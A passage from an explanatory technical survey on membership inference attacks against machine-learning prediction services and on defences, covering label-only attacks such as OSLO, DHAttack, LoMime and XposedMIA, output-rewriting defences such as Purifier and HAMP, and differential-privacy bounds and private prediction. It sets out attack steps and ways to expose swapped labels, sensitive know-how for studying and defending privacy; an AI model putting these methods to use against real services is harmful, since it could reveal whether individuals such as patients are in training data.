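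Chaudhari and colleagues report that at a false-positive rate of 1%, earlier label-only attacks identified 1.1% of the members in a CIFAR-10 test, which is hardly better than picking people at random. LiRA, which uses the scores, identified 16.2%. By this measure, withholding the scores looked like a very good defence in 2023. (Chaudhari and colleagues' own attack did much better with 64 queries per record, but it requires the attacker to plant mislabelled records in the training data first.)

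As with a single threshold on the scores, the weakness comes from ignoring how difficult each record is. If the attacker raises the threshold, the images that still pass are the easy ones, whether or not they are members.

### OSLO: one query per record

Peng, Maji and colleagues (2024) dealt with both the number of queries and the false accusations in *OSLO*, short for "one-shot label-only". The attack does almost all its work on the attacker's own computer:

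1. The attacker trains a group of surrogate models, with several different architectures, on data similar to the target's.
2. They use some of these models to alter the record gradually, so that a model becomes more likely to misclassify it.
3. They stop when the remaining surrogates give the correct class a score below a chosen threshold, such as 0.01.
4. They send the altered record to the service once. If the service still returns the correct class, they call the record a member.

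The amount of alteration therefore differs for each record. It should be just enough to make a model that wasn't trained on the record misclassify it, but too little to have that effect on a model that was. An easy photograph needs a larger change than a difficult one, so it no longer looks like a member merely because it is easy to classify.

The table compares OSLO's precision with that of the best earlier label-only attack at a similar recall. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

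| Data | Recall | OSLO's precision | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 96.2% | 67.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.7% | 92.0% | 82.5% |
| SVHN | 9% | 90.9% | 65.2% |

On CIFAR-10, none of the earlier attacks exceeded 71.4% precision at any recall above 1%, although the best of them used about 6,000 queries per record. On CIFAR-100, OSLO identified 18.9% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, while the earlier attacks identified at most 2.7%.

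The 96.2% figure is based on few records. Peng and colleagues tested 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, so a recall of 5% means about 50 correct accusations and 2 wrong ones. The figure also depends on the equal split. If only one candidate in 100 were a member, the same error rates would produce about four false accusations for every correct one. But an equal split can be realistic. Choquette-Choo and colleagues give the example of an attacker who knows that a person took part in one of two medical studies, but not which one.

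OSLO assumes that the attacker has plenty of suitable data. For CIFAR-10, the attack used 12 surrogate models trained on 25,000 images from the same source as the target's 25,000. The attacker may also need a few known non-members to choose the threshold, but doesn't need to know the target's architecture. Precision stayed above 95% when the target and the surrogates used different training algorithms.

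MemGuard was ineffective against OSLO, as expected. Dropout, regularisation and differentially private training reduced the attack's success only at strong settings, which also lowered the model's test accuracy. Peng and colleagues then tried adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand altered inputs. This raised the attack's false-positive rate to more than 50%, because the model now classified most altered images correctly. But when the attacker trained the surrogates in the same way, OSLO identified 15.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.7%, compared with 7.8% at 0.9% against the ordinary model. The defence also cut test accuracy from 82.6% to 73.8%.

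Detectors that look for series of similar queries have little to work with here, since the service receives one altered image per record.

### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

In DHAttack, by Li, Li and colleagues, the attacker moves a photograph towards a plain white image in equal steps and counts the steps until the label changes, then repeats this on 256 shadow models trained without the photograph. If the count on the target model is unusually high compared with the counts on the shadow models, the photograph is probably a member. Like OSLO, DHAttack calibrates its test to each record, but it needs 30 to 50 queries per record.

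On three CIFAR-10 models, DHAttack identified between 1.6% and 2.9% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The earlier label-only attacks in the comparison, which did not include OSLO, mostly identified less than 0.2% and never more than 0.34%. On one of the models, DHAttack found almost five times as many members as an older attack at that false-positive rate, although its AUC was slightly lower (0.719 against 0.730). It worked less well on shopping records, because their yes-or-no features are difficult to change gradually. LDL lowered its success on one CIFAR-10 model from 1.56% to 0.54%. The number of queries may still reveal the attack, since Lee and colleagues' detector needed only about 20 to flag other attacks on such images.

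*LoMime* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) saves queries in a different way, by copying the model. The attacker starts with a small set of similar records, at most a tenth the size of the training set, and asks the service to label many variations of them. They train a copy on these labels, then run a boundary search on the copy as often as they like. The table shows the attack's accuracy for different total numbers of queries. The gap attack's accuracy is calculated from the target's test accuracy, assuming the target classified all its training records correctly.

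| Data | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries | 1 million queries | Direct attack on target | Gap attack (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 78.3% | 88.3% | – | 88.7% | 70.1% |
| Shopping | 56.3% | 68.0% | 85.0% | 84.9% | 67.2% |
| Hospital stays | 52.9% | 70.9% | 76.6% | 81.0% | 73.2% |

The random-noise attack would need a million queries to check 100 records, at 10,000 each. Copying the model is therefore worthwhile for an attacker who wants to check many people. But with 100,000 queries or fewer, the copies of the shopping and hospital models were hardly better than the gap attack, or worse, and the gap attack needs only one query per record. A cap on total queries could be a useful defence against copying, if the operator can stop attackers from pooling accounts.

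A service that returns only the label must also withhold explanations, because attackers can use them to estimate a record's distance from the decision boundary. *XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with several explanation tools. LIME, a common one, fits a simple linear model around the query and returns its weights, from which the attacker can estimate the distance much as in logistic regression. Other tools return a similar record that would have received a different decision, such as the same loan application with a higher income, and the difference between the two records is an estimate of the distance. After calibrating the attack on 30 to 100 records whose membership they know, the attacker needs only one query per person. The attack's best success rate was 0.95. Operators cannot always withhold explanations, because US law requires lenders to give reasons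 for refusing credit, and EU law requires explanations for some decisions based on high-risk AI systems.

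## Rewriting every score: Purifier and HAMP

A filter that never changes a predicted label cannot hide what the labels reveal about membership. Two later systems, Purifier and HAMP, both replace every score but treat the labels differently. Purifier deliberately returns wrong labels for some training records. HAMP keeps the predicted labels but retrains the model so that they reveal less.

### What Purifier tries to hide

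*Purifier*, presented at an AI conference in 2023, sets out three differences between the outputs for members and non-members:

- **Shape.** A member's vector usually has a higher top score.
- **Statistical distribution.** The vectors of members in the same class lie close together, while those of non-members are more scattered. BlindMI, the attack that compares groups of records, exploits this difference.
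- **Label accuracy.** The model classifies members correctly more often, which is what the gap attack uses.

A neural network called the confidence reformer changes the shape and distribution of the prediction vectors. It compresses each vector into a few numbers, adds Gaussian noise to them and rebuilds a full vector. It also receives the predicted label, so it can learn a separate pattern for each class. The journal version, *Defending Data Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models by Mitigating Prediction Distinguishability* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), compresses each ten-value CIFAR-10 vector and its label to two numbers.

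The operator trains the reformer only on non-members' vectors, so the reformer learns to rebuild vectors of that kind and tends to make a member's vector resemble a non-member's. The noise breaks up the tight clusters that members' vectors form.

### Wrong answers on purpose

The remaining difference is label accuracy. A component called the label swapper picks some training records at random and changes their labels. The share it picks is

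swap rate = (training accuracy − test accuracy) / training accuracy.

The shopping model in the 2023 test correctly classified all of its training records and 84.36% of new ones, so the swap rate was 15.6%. For the selected members, the service returns the class with the second-highest score. The journal version uses a randomly chosen class instead. The operator selects the members once, in advance, so repeating a query doesn't produce a different label.

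To recognise the selected members, the service stores their original prediction vectors and compares every new vector with them. If it finds a very close match, it swaps the label.

The table shows the 2023 results before and after the defence. The attack column gives the most accurate score-based attack in each case. The last column is calculated from the training and test accuracy.

| Data | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Best score-based attack | Gap attack (calculated) |
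|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 99.99% → 97.60% | 95.92% → 95.92% | 56.3% → 51.7% | 52.0% → 50.8% |
| Shopping, 100 classes | 100% → 86.59% | 84.36% → 83.23% | 70.4% → 51.7% | 57.8% → 51.7% |
| FaceScrub faces | 100% → 77.58% | 77.68% → 77.52% | 75.0% → 51.6% | 61.2% → 50.0% |

These results are more believable than the original ones for MemGuard, because the best attack is never clearly weaker than the gap attack. One of the attackers also knew the defence and trained on the rewritten vectors, but did no better than guessing. Boundary search was harder to stop: its AUC on the face photographs fell from 0.77 to 0.62, still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

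Yang and colleagues extended the membership tests to nine attacks and to CIFAR-100, hospital-stay and location data. Test accuracy fell by no more than 0.7 percentage points on most datasets and by 2.02 points on CIFAR-100. They attribute the loss to the swapper, which sometimes misclassifies a non-member as a stored member.

Test accuracy misses much of the harm the defence does to the model's outputs. On the face data, the defended model misclassifies more than a fifth of its training records. This matters if the customers are also in the training data, as a hospital's returning patients might be. Neither version of Purifier measures score distortion.

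### How swapped labels could expose members

The label swapper uses a list of members, unlike an ordinary output filter, so its answers can reveal information about membership that the original answers did not.

Suppose a shopper's record is so typical that models trained without it almost always classify it correctly. If the defended service returns the wrong class, the record is most likely a member whose label was swapped. With a swap rate of 15.6%, a single query would expose roughly one in six such members. Mistaken matches would also give a few non-members wrong labels, but test accuracy on the shopping data fell by only about one point.

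The swapper equalises average accuracy across the two groups, but an attacker who knows how difficult each record is can judge each one individually. None of the attacks in the 2023 test did this. The journal version added LiRA, but in a form that treats only an unusually high score as evidence of membership. To detect swapped labels, an attacker would also need to treat a surprising mistake as evidence. Both versions measured average accuracy and AUC, which could also hide members exposed by swapped labels.

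An attacker could also look for swapped labels by submitting slightly altered copies of a record. On the face photographs, *Purifier* reports accurate detection of altered members when no pixel changes by more than 10⁻¹⁰, but the smallest possible change to a pixel in an ordinary digital photograph is about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a change of 0.004 is enough to avoid the match, the service returns the model's original label for the copy. An attacker who sees the label change from wrong to right would then have good reason to suspect a swap.

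### A transformation with one setting

Not every rewriting defence needs a new neural network. The method of Ye, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *One Parameter Defense*, has a single setting, ε, and never changes the order of the scores. It works in two steps:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into one interval per score, with boundaries halfway between neighbouring scores. In each interval, randomly choose one of five evenly spaced values, favouring those near the original score.
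2. Turn the chosen values y₁ to yₖ into probabilities with the formula e^(εyᵢ/2) / (e^(εy₁/2) + … + e^(εyₖ/2)).

For scores of 0.2 and 0.8, the intervals run from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1. If the method chooses 0.4 and 0.9 from these intervals, it returns about 0.38 and 0.62 when ε is 2, or 0.49 and 0.51 when ε is 0.1. With a smaller ε, the returned scores reveal less about the original ones and are less useful to the customer.

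On handwritten digits, an ε of 0.1 lowered the accuracy of a neural-network attack from 72.3% to 50.3%. Ye and colleagues measured distortion as the straight-line distance between the old and new vectors, which averaged 0.948. A completely confident prediction over ten classes is 0.949 away from a vector with 0.1 for every class. The service was therefore returning almost equal scores for all ten digits, which corresponds to a score distortion of about 1.8 out of 2. A 2020 forerunner of Purifier distorted the scores much less, at 0.287, but the same attack was 68.2% accurate. With MemGuard, the distortion was 0.392 and the attack was 55.3% accurate.

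A capable attacker would again do better than the reported attack. On a dataset of clothing photographs, the model had a training accuracy of 99.74% and a test accuracy of 92.73%, so the gap attack would be right 53.5% of the time. The neural-network attack was right only 50.1% of the time, even though it had the labels. Ye and colleagues tried to train an attack on the rewritten scores, but the training did not converge. A more persistent attacker, or one using a simpler attack, might have done better.

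The method's differential-privacy guarantee protects the original prediction vector, not the training data, so it does not limit how well an attacker can infer membership.

### HAMP's two parts

HAMP (High Accuracy and Membership Privacy) comes from the 2024 security conference paper *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing*. It combines a change to training with a filter on the output.

HAMP trains the model on soft labels, which give the correct class a target score below the usual 1. The operator chooses how much entropy the soft labels must have, as a share of the maximum possible. For 100 classes and a share of 0.8, the setting for the shopping data, the correct class gets a target of about 34%, and the other classes divide the rest equally.

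A second change, the entropy regulariser, rewards the model for spreading its scores. Training minimises

distance between soft label and prediction − α × entropy of prediction,

where α sets how strongly the entropy counts. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With a larger α, the model becomes less confident, but too large a value makes it inaccurate. On the shopping data, raising α from 0.01 to 0.1 cut test accuracy from 81% to 33%.

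These changes also affect the labels, because they bring training records closer to the decision boundary. On CIFAR-100, they more than halved the difference between members and non-members in how far an attacker had to alter a record to change its label.

The interface part then replaces the real scores with the model's scores for a randomly generated input, such as an image of random pixels. The service rearranges these scores so that the classes keep their original ranking. In the paper's example, the model gives three classes scores of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, and a random input produces 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The customer receives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, a distortion of 0.70.

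Only the order of the returned scores depends on the customer's record, so a ranked list of classes with no scores would give customers and attackers the same information. The ranking contains more information than the label alone, and may be useful to someone who wants to see the second and third most likely diagnoses. But it does not show whether the first diagnosis is nearly certain or a close call.

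The paper does not report score distortion, but its entropy figures allow a rough estimate. On the shopping data, the average entropy for new records rose from 0.58 to 4.49, close to the maximum of 4.61. If all the lower scores were equal, an entropy of 4.49 would mean a top score of about 0.09. A customer who would otherwise have seen 95% would then see 9%, a distortion of about 1.7.

### HAMP's original results

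The paper tested HAMP against nine attacks on the shopping, hospital and location data, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For LiRA, the attacker's shadow models went through the same training and filtering as the target. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the best attack on each dataset identified 0.8% of members on average, down from 13.5% without a defence. Test accuracy fell by 0.46 percentage points on average and by at most 1.1.

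The researchers also tested the parts separately on the shopping data, which shows what an operator would gain from the interface part alone.

| Parts in use | Test accuracy | Members identified at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.85% | 14.37% |
| Interface part only | 80.85% | 8.51% |
| Soft labels only | 81.75% | 4.76% |
| Regulariser only | 81.10% | 3.39% |
| Soft labels and regulariser | 81.15% | 1.86% |
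| All three | 81.15% | 0.40% |

Most of the protection came from training. On its own, the interface part left more than half of the leak, about the same as MemGuard, which left 8.84% on the same data. However, the interface part added only 0.4 milliseconds per answer, compared with 354 for MemGuard.

The label-only attacks in the test were early ones, which identified at most 0.12% of members at this false-positive rate even without a defence. Their failure against HAMP is therefore weak evidence that stronger label-only attacks, such as OSLO, would also fail.

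### The 2024 re-evaluation

Aerni and colleagues re-tested five defences without formal guarantees, and HAMP was one of them. The other four all work through training:

- RelaxLoss stops the training loss from falling below a set level.
- SELENA trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final model on predictions for records that the predicting models had not seen.
- Data-free distillation trains a new model on synthetic images labelled by the original one.
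- Self-supervised learning learns most of what it knows about images without using their labels.

Purifier was not in the test. The researchers left out its 2020 forerunner, along with MemGuard, because earlier work had already broken them.

The re-evaluation focused on the people most at risk. Aerni and colleagues measured how uneven the risk is using 20,000 models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified about 4% of members overall. LiRA identified the most exposed image as a member in 99.9% of the models trained on it.

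Training 20,000 models for each defence would have taken too much computation, so the researchers trained 64 per defence and used 500 test records, called canaries, chosen to be about as exposed as the most exposed real record. They put each canary in the training data of half the models. For HAMP, the canaries were photographs with randomly chosen wrong labels.

HAMP's filter cannot hide everything, because it preserves the predicted label. Suppose the training data contains a picture of a frog labelled "truck". A model trained without the picture will probably classify it as a frog. If the model classifies it as a truck, it has probably memorised the wrong label. The filter leaves that label unchanged, so an attacker can still use it as evidence that the picture was in the training data.

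The researchers also replaced LiRA with an attack adapted to HAMP. The attacker sends 18 mirrored and shifted versions of a picture and notes which ones the model classifies correctly. For each picture, the attacker uses shadow models to learn which patterns of right and wrong answers indicate membership. On ordinary photographs, LiRA identified 2.1% of members, and the adapted attack identified almost three times as many. On the canaries, the adapted attack identified 28.5%.

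The table compares all the defences at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The last column uses the attack and canaries the researchers chose for each defence. SimCLR and MoCo are self-supervised learning methods, and the attack on their canaries had access to the model's internals.

| Defence | Test accuracy | LiRA, ordinary photographs | Adapted test, canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 13.4% | 100% |
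| HAMP | 88.3% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.9% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | 93.1% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Data-free distillation | 92.4% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| SimCLR | 88.2% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| MoCo | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 91.9% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

HAMP did best of the five defences, but still exposed more than a quarter of the canaries. Data-free distillation looked safer than HAMP on ordinary photographs but much worse on the canaries, so an operator who relied on the usual test could have picked the wrong defence.

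When the researchers removed HAMP's interface part and left the scores visible, LiRA identified more than twice as many canaries as the adapted attack did against the full defence. They suspect that stronger label-only attacks, with more queries, could close that gap.

HAMP also reduced accuracy far more here than in the original test. The re-evaluation used the strongest settings that still gave at least 88% test accuracy, more than six points below the undefended model. The original test compared HAMP with an undefended CIFAR-10 model that was only 86.7% accurate, which was easier to match.

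### How strong is the DP-SGD comparison?

DP-SGD is the standard method for training a model with differential privacy. At each training step, it limits how much any one record can change the model and adds random noise to the total change. With enough noise, this gives a meaningful privacy guarantee, but it usually greatly lowers accuracy. In HAMP's original test, DP-SGD at ε = 4 lowered test accuracy by an average of 23.8 points.

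Aerni and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair because HAMP offers no privacy guarantee. They used newer training techniques and reduced the noise until DP-SGD was as accurate as HAMP. The resulting ε was above 3,000, which guarantees practically nothing. Yet their best attack on this model identified 2.7% of the canaries, about a tenth of the figure for HAMP.

But the evidence comes from a single dataset of small photographs, and HAMP's researchers had already tried DP-SGD with less noise on the shopping data. With a strict limit on each record's influence, attacks identified 0.67% of members, but accuracy fell by 8.2 points. With a looser limit and no noise, accuracy fell by less than one point, but attacks identified 3.86% of members. With HAMP, attacks identified 0.40% and accuracy did not fall. These figures cover ordinary records and use the weaker attacks, and the DP-SGD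 models lacked the newer training techniques. Even so, they leave open whether DP-SGD would be the better defence for shopping or hospital records.

An operator can also strengthen the defence only up to a point. DP-SGD exposed 63.2% of the canaries at 91.9% accuracy, more than HAMP exposed at 88.3% accuracy.

### What still counts as an interface measure

An operator who cannot retrain the model can use only some of these methods, including HAMP's interface part and the one-parameter transformation. HAMP's interface part needs only the model's outputs for the query and for random inputs. Both methods preserve every label, so they do not weaken label-only attacks.

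Purifier's reformer can also be added to a finished model, but by itself it does little against label-only attacks. Yang and colleagues tested it against an attack that uses the service's labels to train a copy of the model. The reformer lowered the attack's AUC by 0.012 on CIFAR-10 and 0.002 on CIFAR-100. Adding the label swapper lowered it by a further 0.021 on CIFAR-10 and 0.064 on CIFAR-100.

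The swapper leaves the model's parameters unchanged, but the operator must know who the members are, keep their prediction vectors on the live system and search them at every query. In the journal version's test on shopping data, this made answers about 67 times slower. The stored vectors are also sensitive, because anyone who stole them could check whether a person's record matches one.

Soft labels, the entropy regulariser and DP-SGD all change the model itself. They can reduce what the labels reveal without giving chosen members wrong answers, but a company that only resells access to somebody else's model cannot use them. An operator who can retrain the model can also limit the returned scores afterwards. On HAMP's shopping model, this cut the share of members that the tested attacks identified from 1.86% to 0.40%.

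## Noisy predictions with a differential-privacy guarantee

Differential privacy puts a proven limit on what an attacker can learn about a training record with any attack, even one not yet invented. The filters described so far offer no useful guarantee of this kind.

### The definition

A randomised procedure M, such as a prediction service, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set O of possible outputs,

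Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

Suppose ε is 1 and δ is 0. If a service gives a certain answer 10% of the time when a patient's record is not in the training data, it can give that answer at most 27.2% of the time when the record is included, because e^ε is about 2.72. A smaller ε brings the two probabilities closer together. δ allows for a small chance that the guarantee fails, and operators usually set it below 1 divided by the number of training records.

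### The cap on membership inference

The definition limits an attacker's accuracy directly. Let TPR be the attack's true-positive rate and FPR its false-positive rate. Applying the definition first to the outputs that lead the attacker to say "member", and then to those that lead to "non-member", gives

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ.

With even prior odds, the attack's accuracy is (TPR + 1 − FPR)/2. Adding the two lines and solving for the accuracy gives

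accuracy ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε).

*Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues, 2020) proves an equivalent bound. For δ = 10⁻⁵, *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) gives a cap of 73.11% at ε = 1 and 52.50% at ε = 0.1. The first of the two lines, which also appears in *That which we call private* (2019), limits confident accusations as well. The table applies both limits to a range of values.

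| ε | Highest possible accuracy | Highest possible share of members identified at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

At ε = 1, the limit on confident claims of membership is much stricter than one would guess from the 73.1% figure. At ε = 8, neither limit constrains attacks in practice, although real attacks may still succeed far less often than the limits allow.

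If the odds of membership are not even to begin with, one observation can multiply them by at most e^ε when δ = 0. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) gives the bound in this form. With ε = 1, an attacker who initially puts a person's chance of being a member at 1% can raise that estimate to at most 2.7%.

A δ above zero weakens this protection for rare events. For example, a service could print its whole training set on one occasion in 100,000 and otherwise reveal nothing. It would satisfy the definition with δ = 10⁻⁵, yet an attacker who identifies records as training members only on that occasion would always be right. *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) shows that (ε, δ)-differential privacy caps an attack's accuracy but, for this reason, not the precision of its rarest positive guesses.

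The cap also assumes that members and non-members come independently from the same population. Humphries and colleagues tested attacks where this assumption failed, for example where all the members came from one hospital's region and all the non-members from elsewhere. Differential privacy hides the effect of one patient, but the model still learns what that region's patients have in common, and an attacker can use this to recognise them. When the researchers split a dataset into two dissimilar clusters, attacks could identify the members perfectly even though the model was trained with differential privacy.

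### Protecting the answers instead of the model

The usual way to get the guarantee is to train the model privately, for example with DP-SGD. The finished model is then differentially private. No calculation on a differentially private output can weaken the guarantee, so the operator can answer any number of queries or even publish the model.

In *Privacy-preserving Prediction*, Dwork and Feldman (2018) proposed protecting only the model's answers. The operator trains the model in the ordinary way, keeps it secret and adds noise when answering each query. Differential privacy must then hold for the complete sequence of queries and answers, even if the attacker chooses each query after seeing all the earlier answers. Each answer therefore adds to the possible privacy loss. If each one is ε₀-differentially private, B answers together are at worst Bε₀-differentially private, so the operator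 has to fix a total ε and a query budget B in advance.

Private prediction can need less data than private training. Dwork and Feldman studied learning a cut-off on a line, such as the blood-pressure reading above which doctors prescribe a drug. For private training with δ = 0, the number of examples required grows with the logarithm of the number of possible readings. Their method for answering a single query privately needs a number of examples that does not depend on how many readings are possible.

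### Noise on the logits

Prediction sensitivity is the closest relative of the noise defences tested on safety classifiers and code models. It also adds random noise to the logits, but in proportion to how far one record can move them. Van der Maaten and Hannun (2020), in *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction*, give a version for models with several classes. It draws a noise vector b with probability density proportional to e^(−β‖b‖), where ‖b‖ is the length of the vector and

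β = Nλε / (2KB).

N is the number of training records, λ is the regularisation strength, and K is the steepest slope of the loss, which is √2 for the usual classification loss. A smaller β means more noise.

The formula comes from a limit on the trained model. Replacing one record moves the model's parameters by a distance of at most 2K/(Nλ), because each record contributes only 1/N of the average loss and the regularisation resists large changes. If no input vector is longer than 1, the logits move by at most the same distance. The proof requires all of the following:

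- The loss is strictly convex, which means that it has a single lowest point, and it is smooth.
- The regularisation term is strongly convex and smooth.
- The model is linear, so each logit is a weighted sum of the features.
- The slope of the loss never exceeds K.
- No input vector has a length above 1.

Suppose a clinic trains such a model on 10,000 patients to predict one of three outcomes, with λ = 0.01 and a total ε of 1. One patient can move the logits by at most 2.83/100 = 0.028. The table shows how much noise the clinic must add to each logit for different query budgets.

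| Query budget | β | Standard deviation of the noise on each logit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.4 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 3.54 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.354 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.0354 | 57 |

For a patient with logits of 5, 2 and 1, the clinic can answer ten queries with little risk of naming the wrong outcome. With a budget of 100 queries, the noise is larger than the gap between the top two logits, and the answers are nearly useless. Training on ten times as many patients would reduce the noise to a tenth.

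Accepting a small δ slows this growth, so that the total ε rises roughly with the square root of the number of answers. But no choice of δ extends the method to neural networks. They aren't linear and their loss isn't convex, so nobody has a useful limit on how far one record can move their logits.

### Noisy votes

Sample-and-aggregate avoids this problem by splitting the data into separate parts, training one model on each and having the models vote on every query. Each record is in only one part, so it can change at most one vote, whatever kind of model the operator uses.

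The service must not simply return the winner, since one vote could decide a close result. In Dwork and Feldman's method for two classes, the service returns the first class with probability

e^(εv/2) / (1 + e^(εv/2)),

where v is the number of votes for the first class minus the number for the second. If one model changes its vote, v changes by 2, which changes the probability of either answer by a factor of at most e^ε.

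If 100 models vote 52 to 48, v is 4. With ε = 1, the service then returns the majority class 88.1% of the time. If one record changes a vote, making the result 51 to 49, that probability falls to 73.1%. The chance of returning the minority class rises from 11.9% to 26.9%, a factor of 2.26, which is within the limit of 2.72.

A vote of 90 to 10 gives v = 80, so the noise has little effect on a single query. The table shows how often the service returns the majority class when it splits a total ε of 1 equally across its query budget.

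| Query budget | ε per query | Vote of 90 to 10 | Vote of 52 to 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 88.1% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 98.2% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 59.9% | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 51.0% | 50.05% |

With a δ of 10⁻⁵, the operator could set ε to about 0.02 for each of 100 queries instead of 0.01. The service would then return the majority class 69% of the time in the 90-to-10 case, which is better but still poor.

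More models would produce larger margins, but each would be trained on less data. With 10,000 records split among 100 models, each is trained on only 100 records.

PATE, a system from 2016, is the best-known example of this approach. It adds noise to the number of votes that the models, known as teachers, cast for each class, and returns the class with the highest noisy count. A 2018 refinement counts a smaller privacy loss for a query on which most teachers agree. It can also withhold an answer when the vote is too close, as Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) explain in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*. The refinement helps because many real queries are easy. But the privacy loss it counts depends on the private data, so the operator cannot publish the running total without protecting it too.

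### Why the guarantee covers label-only attacks

MemGuard and the other filters that preserve every label do not defend against label-only attacks. The noisy vote returns only a label, which is sometimes wrong, and prediction sensitivity can also change which class comes first. In both cases, the guarantee covers the label and anything an attacker calculates from a series of labels.

The guarantee also covers the gap attack. With ε = 0.1, no attack can be right more than 52.5% of the time, so the released labels can be only about 5 percentage points more accurate on training records than on new ones. The shopping network from 2017 had a gap of about 33 points. A private service built on such a network would have to close most of that gap, either by adding noise or by combining models that were each trained on only part of the data.

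Attacks that locate the decision boundary need many queries, and each query counts against the privacy budget, even if it uses a slightly altered copy of the same record. Averaging the answers therefore does not get an attacker around the limit, although it can defeat noise that has no such guarantee. The same limit applies to an attack such as OSLO, which needs only one query.

### When the budget runs out or users pool their answers

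After the last query in the budget, the operator can stop the service, switch to answers that do not depend on the private data, or continue with a weaker guarantee. Suppose each answer adds 0.01 to the total ε. The cap on an attacker's accuracy is then 73.1% after 100 answers, 88.1% after 200 and 99.97% after 800. Resetting the count every month doesn't help if the service still uses the same training data, because the attacker keeps the old answers.

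The budget has to cover all customers together. If ten customers each have a separate budget with ε = 1 and share their answers, the total ε can reach 10, and the cap rises to 99.995%. A single person with ten accounts can do the same. A shared budget prevents this, but one busy or malicious customer can then use up everybody's queries.

Resending a stored answer uses none of the privacy budget, but PATE includes a more thorough solution. The operator uses the budget to label a fixed set of public inputs, then trains a new "student" model on those labels. The student never sees the private data, so it can answer any number of queries without revealing more about that data than the labels did. This requires suitable public inputs, and the student inherits any mistakes in the labels.

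### Private prediction against private training

In 2020, Van der Maaten and Hannun mostly found that private prediction needs more noise than private training, even though an attacker with no access to the model's weights is weaker than one who has them. They compared prediction sensitivity and a noisy vote with three methods of private training, repeating each experiment 100 times. The vote used 256 linear models for handwritten digits and 16 neural networks for CIFAR-10. The table gives the results for ε = 1.

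| Task | δ | Noisy vote more accurate | Private training as good or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0 | Up to about 80 queries | Above about 80 queries |
| Handwritten digits | 10⁻⁵ | At no budget | At every budget |
| CIFAR-10 | 10⁻⁵ | Up to about 5 queries | Above about 5 queries |

Prediction sensitivity did poorly at a budget of 100 queries, whatever the value of ε. The vote was more competitive when training data were scarce, because averaging over many models reduces overfitting. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 10 queries, even the best private method at ε = 5 was at least 30% less accurate than the ordinary network, which classified 86.6% of new images correctly.

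The comparison probably favoured the vote unfairly. In the version that van der Maaten and Hannun describe, the probability of each class is proportional to e^(ε × votes/B). When a model changes its vote, one count goes up and another goes down, so the privacy loss can be twice the stated ε. Dwork and Feldman's proof halves the exponent to avoid this. With the correct amount of noise, private training would have outperformed the vote at even smaller budgets.

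Van der Maaten and Hannun counted the same privacy loss for every query, however strongly the models agreed. They suggest that accounting like PATE's could make private prediction more competitive. Zhu and colleagues think few operators have adopted private prediction because of a deeper problem. Researchers can calculate tight limits on one record's effect only for simple models, and a vote gets its guarantee from the counting of votes, not from the stability of the models themselves.

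### An audit of four systems

The formal guarantee is an upper limit, so the true leakage may be much lower. In *Auditing Private Prediction*, Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues (2024) attacked four voting systems to find a lower limit on the leakage. They compared how often each system returned each label with and without a particular record. A single noisy label reveals so little that they needed about 100 million trials per query. Retraining all the teachers for each trial was impossible, so for PATE they estimated how the teachers tend to vote from a smaller number of training runs and simulated the rest.

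Besides PATE, the audit covered three systems:

- CaPC lets several organisations vote together, each with a model trained on its own data.
- PromptPATE uses a language model as every teacher and puts a different private example in each prompt.
- Private-kNN has no trained teachers. It selects the training records most similar to the query, and each votes for its own label.

Among the three teacher-based systems, PATE leaked least and PromptPATE most, relative to the theoretical maximum for the votes. The difference depends on how reliably one record can change a vote. PATE assigns records to teachers at random, and one record among many may not alter a teacher's answer. The PromptPATE test used one example per prompt, so replacing that example could flip the vote every time.

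The choice of queries mattered even more. Attackers who repeated the same well-chosen query learned far more than those who saw only answers to ordinary queries. With ordinary queries, PATE's measured leakage was negligible, even when the attacker had planted a mislabelled record in the training data. This is encouraging for student models, which learn from answers to ordinary queries. Chadha and colleagues also recommend storing answers for reuse, because their strongest attacks relied on exact repeats.

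Researchers calculated the exact leakage for particular votes and found it well below the figure from PATE's accounting. Operators may therefore be adding more noise than they need. But low leakage in an audit does not prove that a system is safe, and the researchers acknowledge that someone could design better attacks for ordinary queries.

### Next-token prediction

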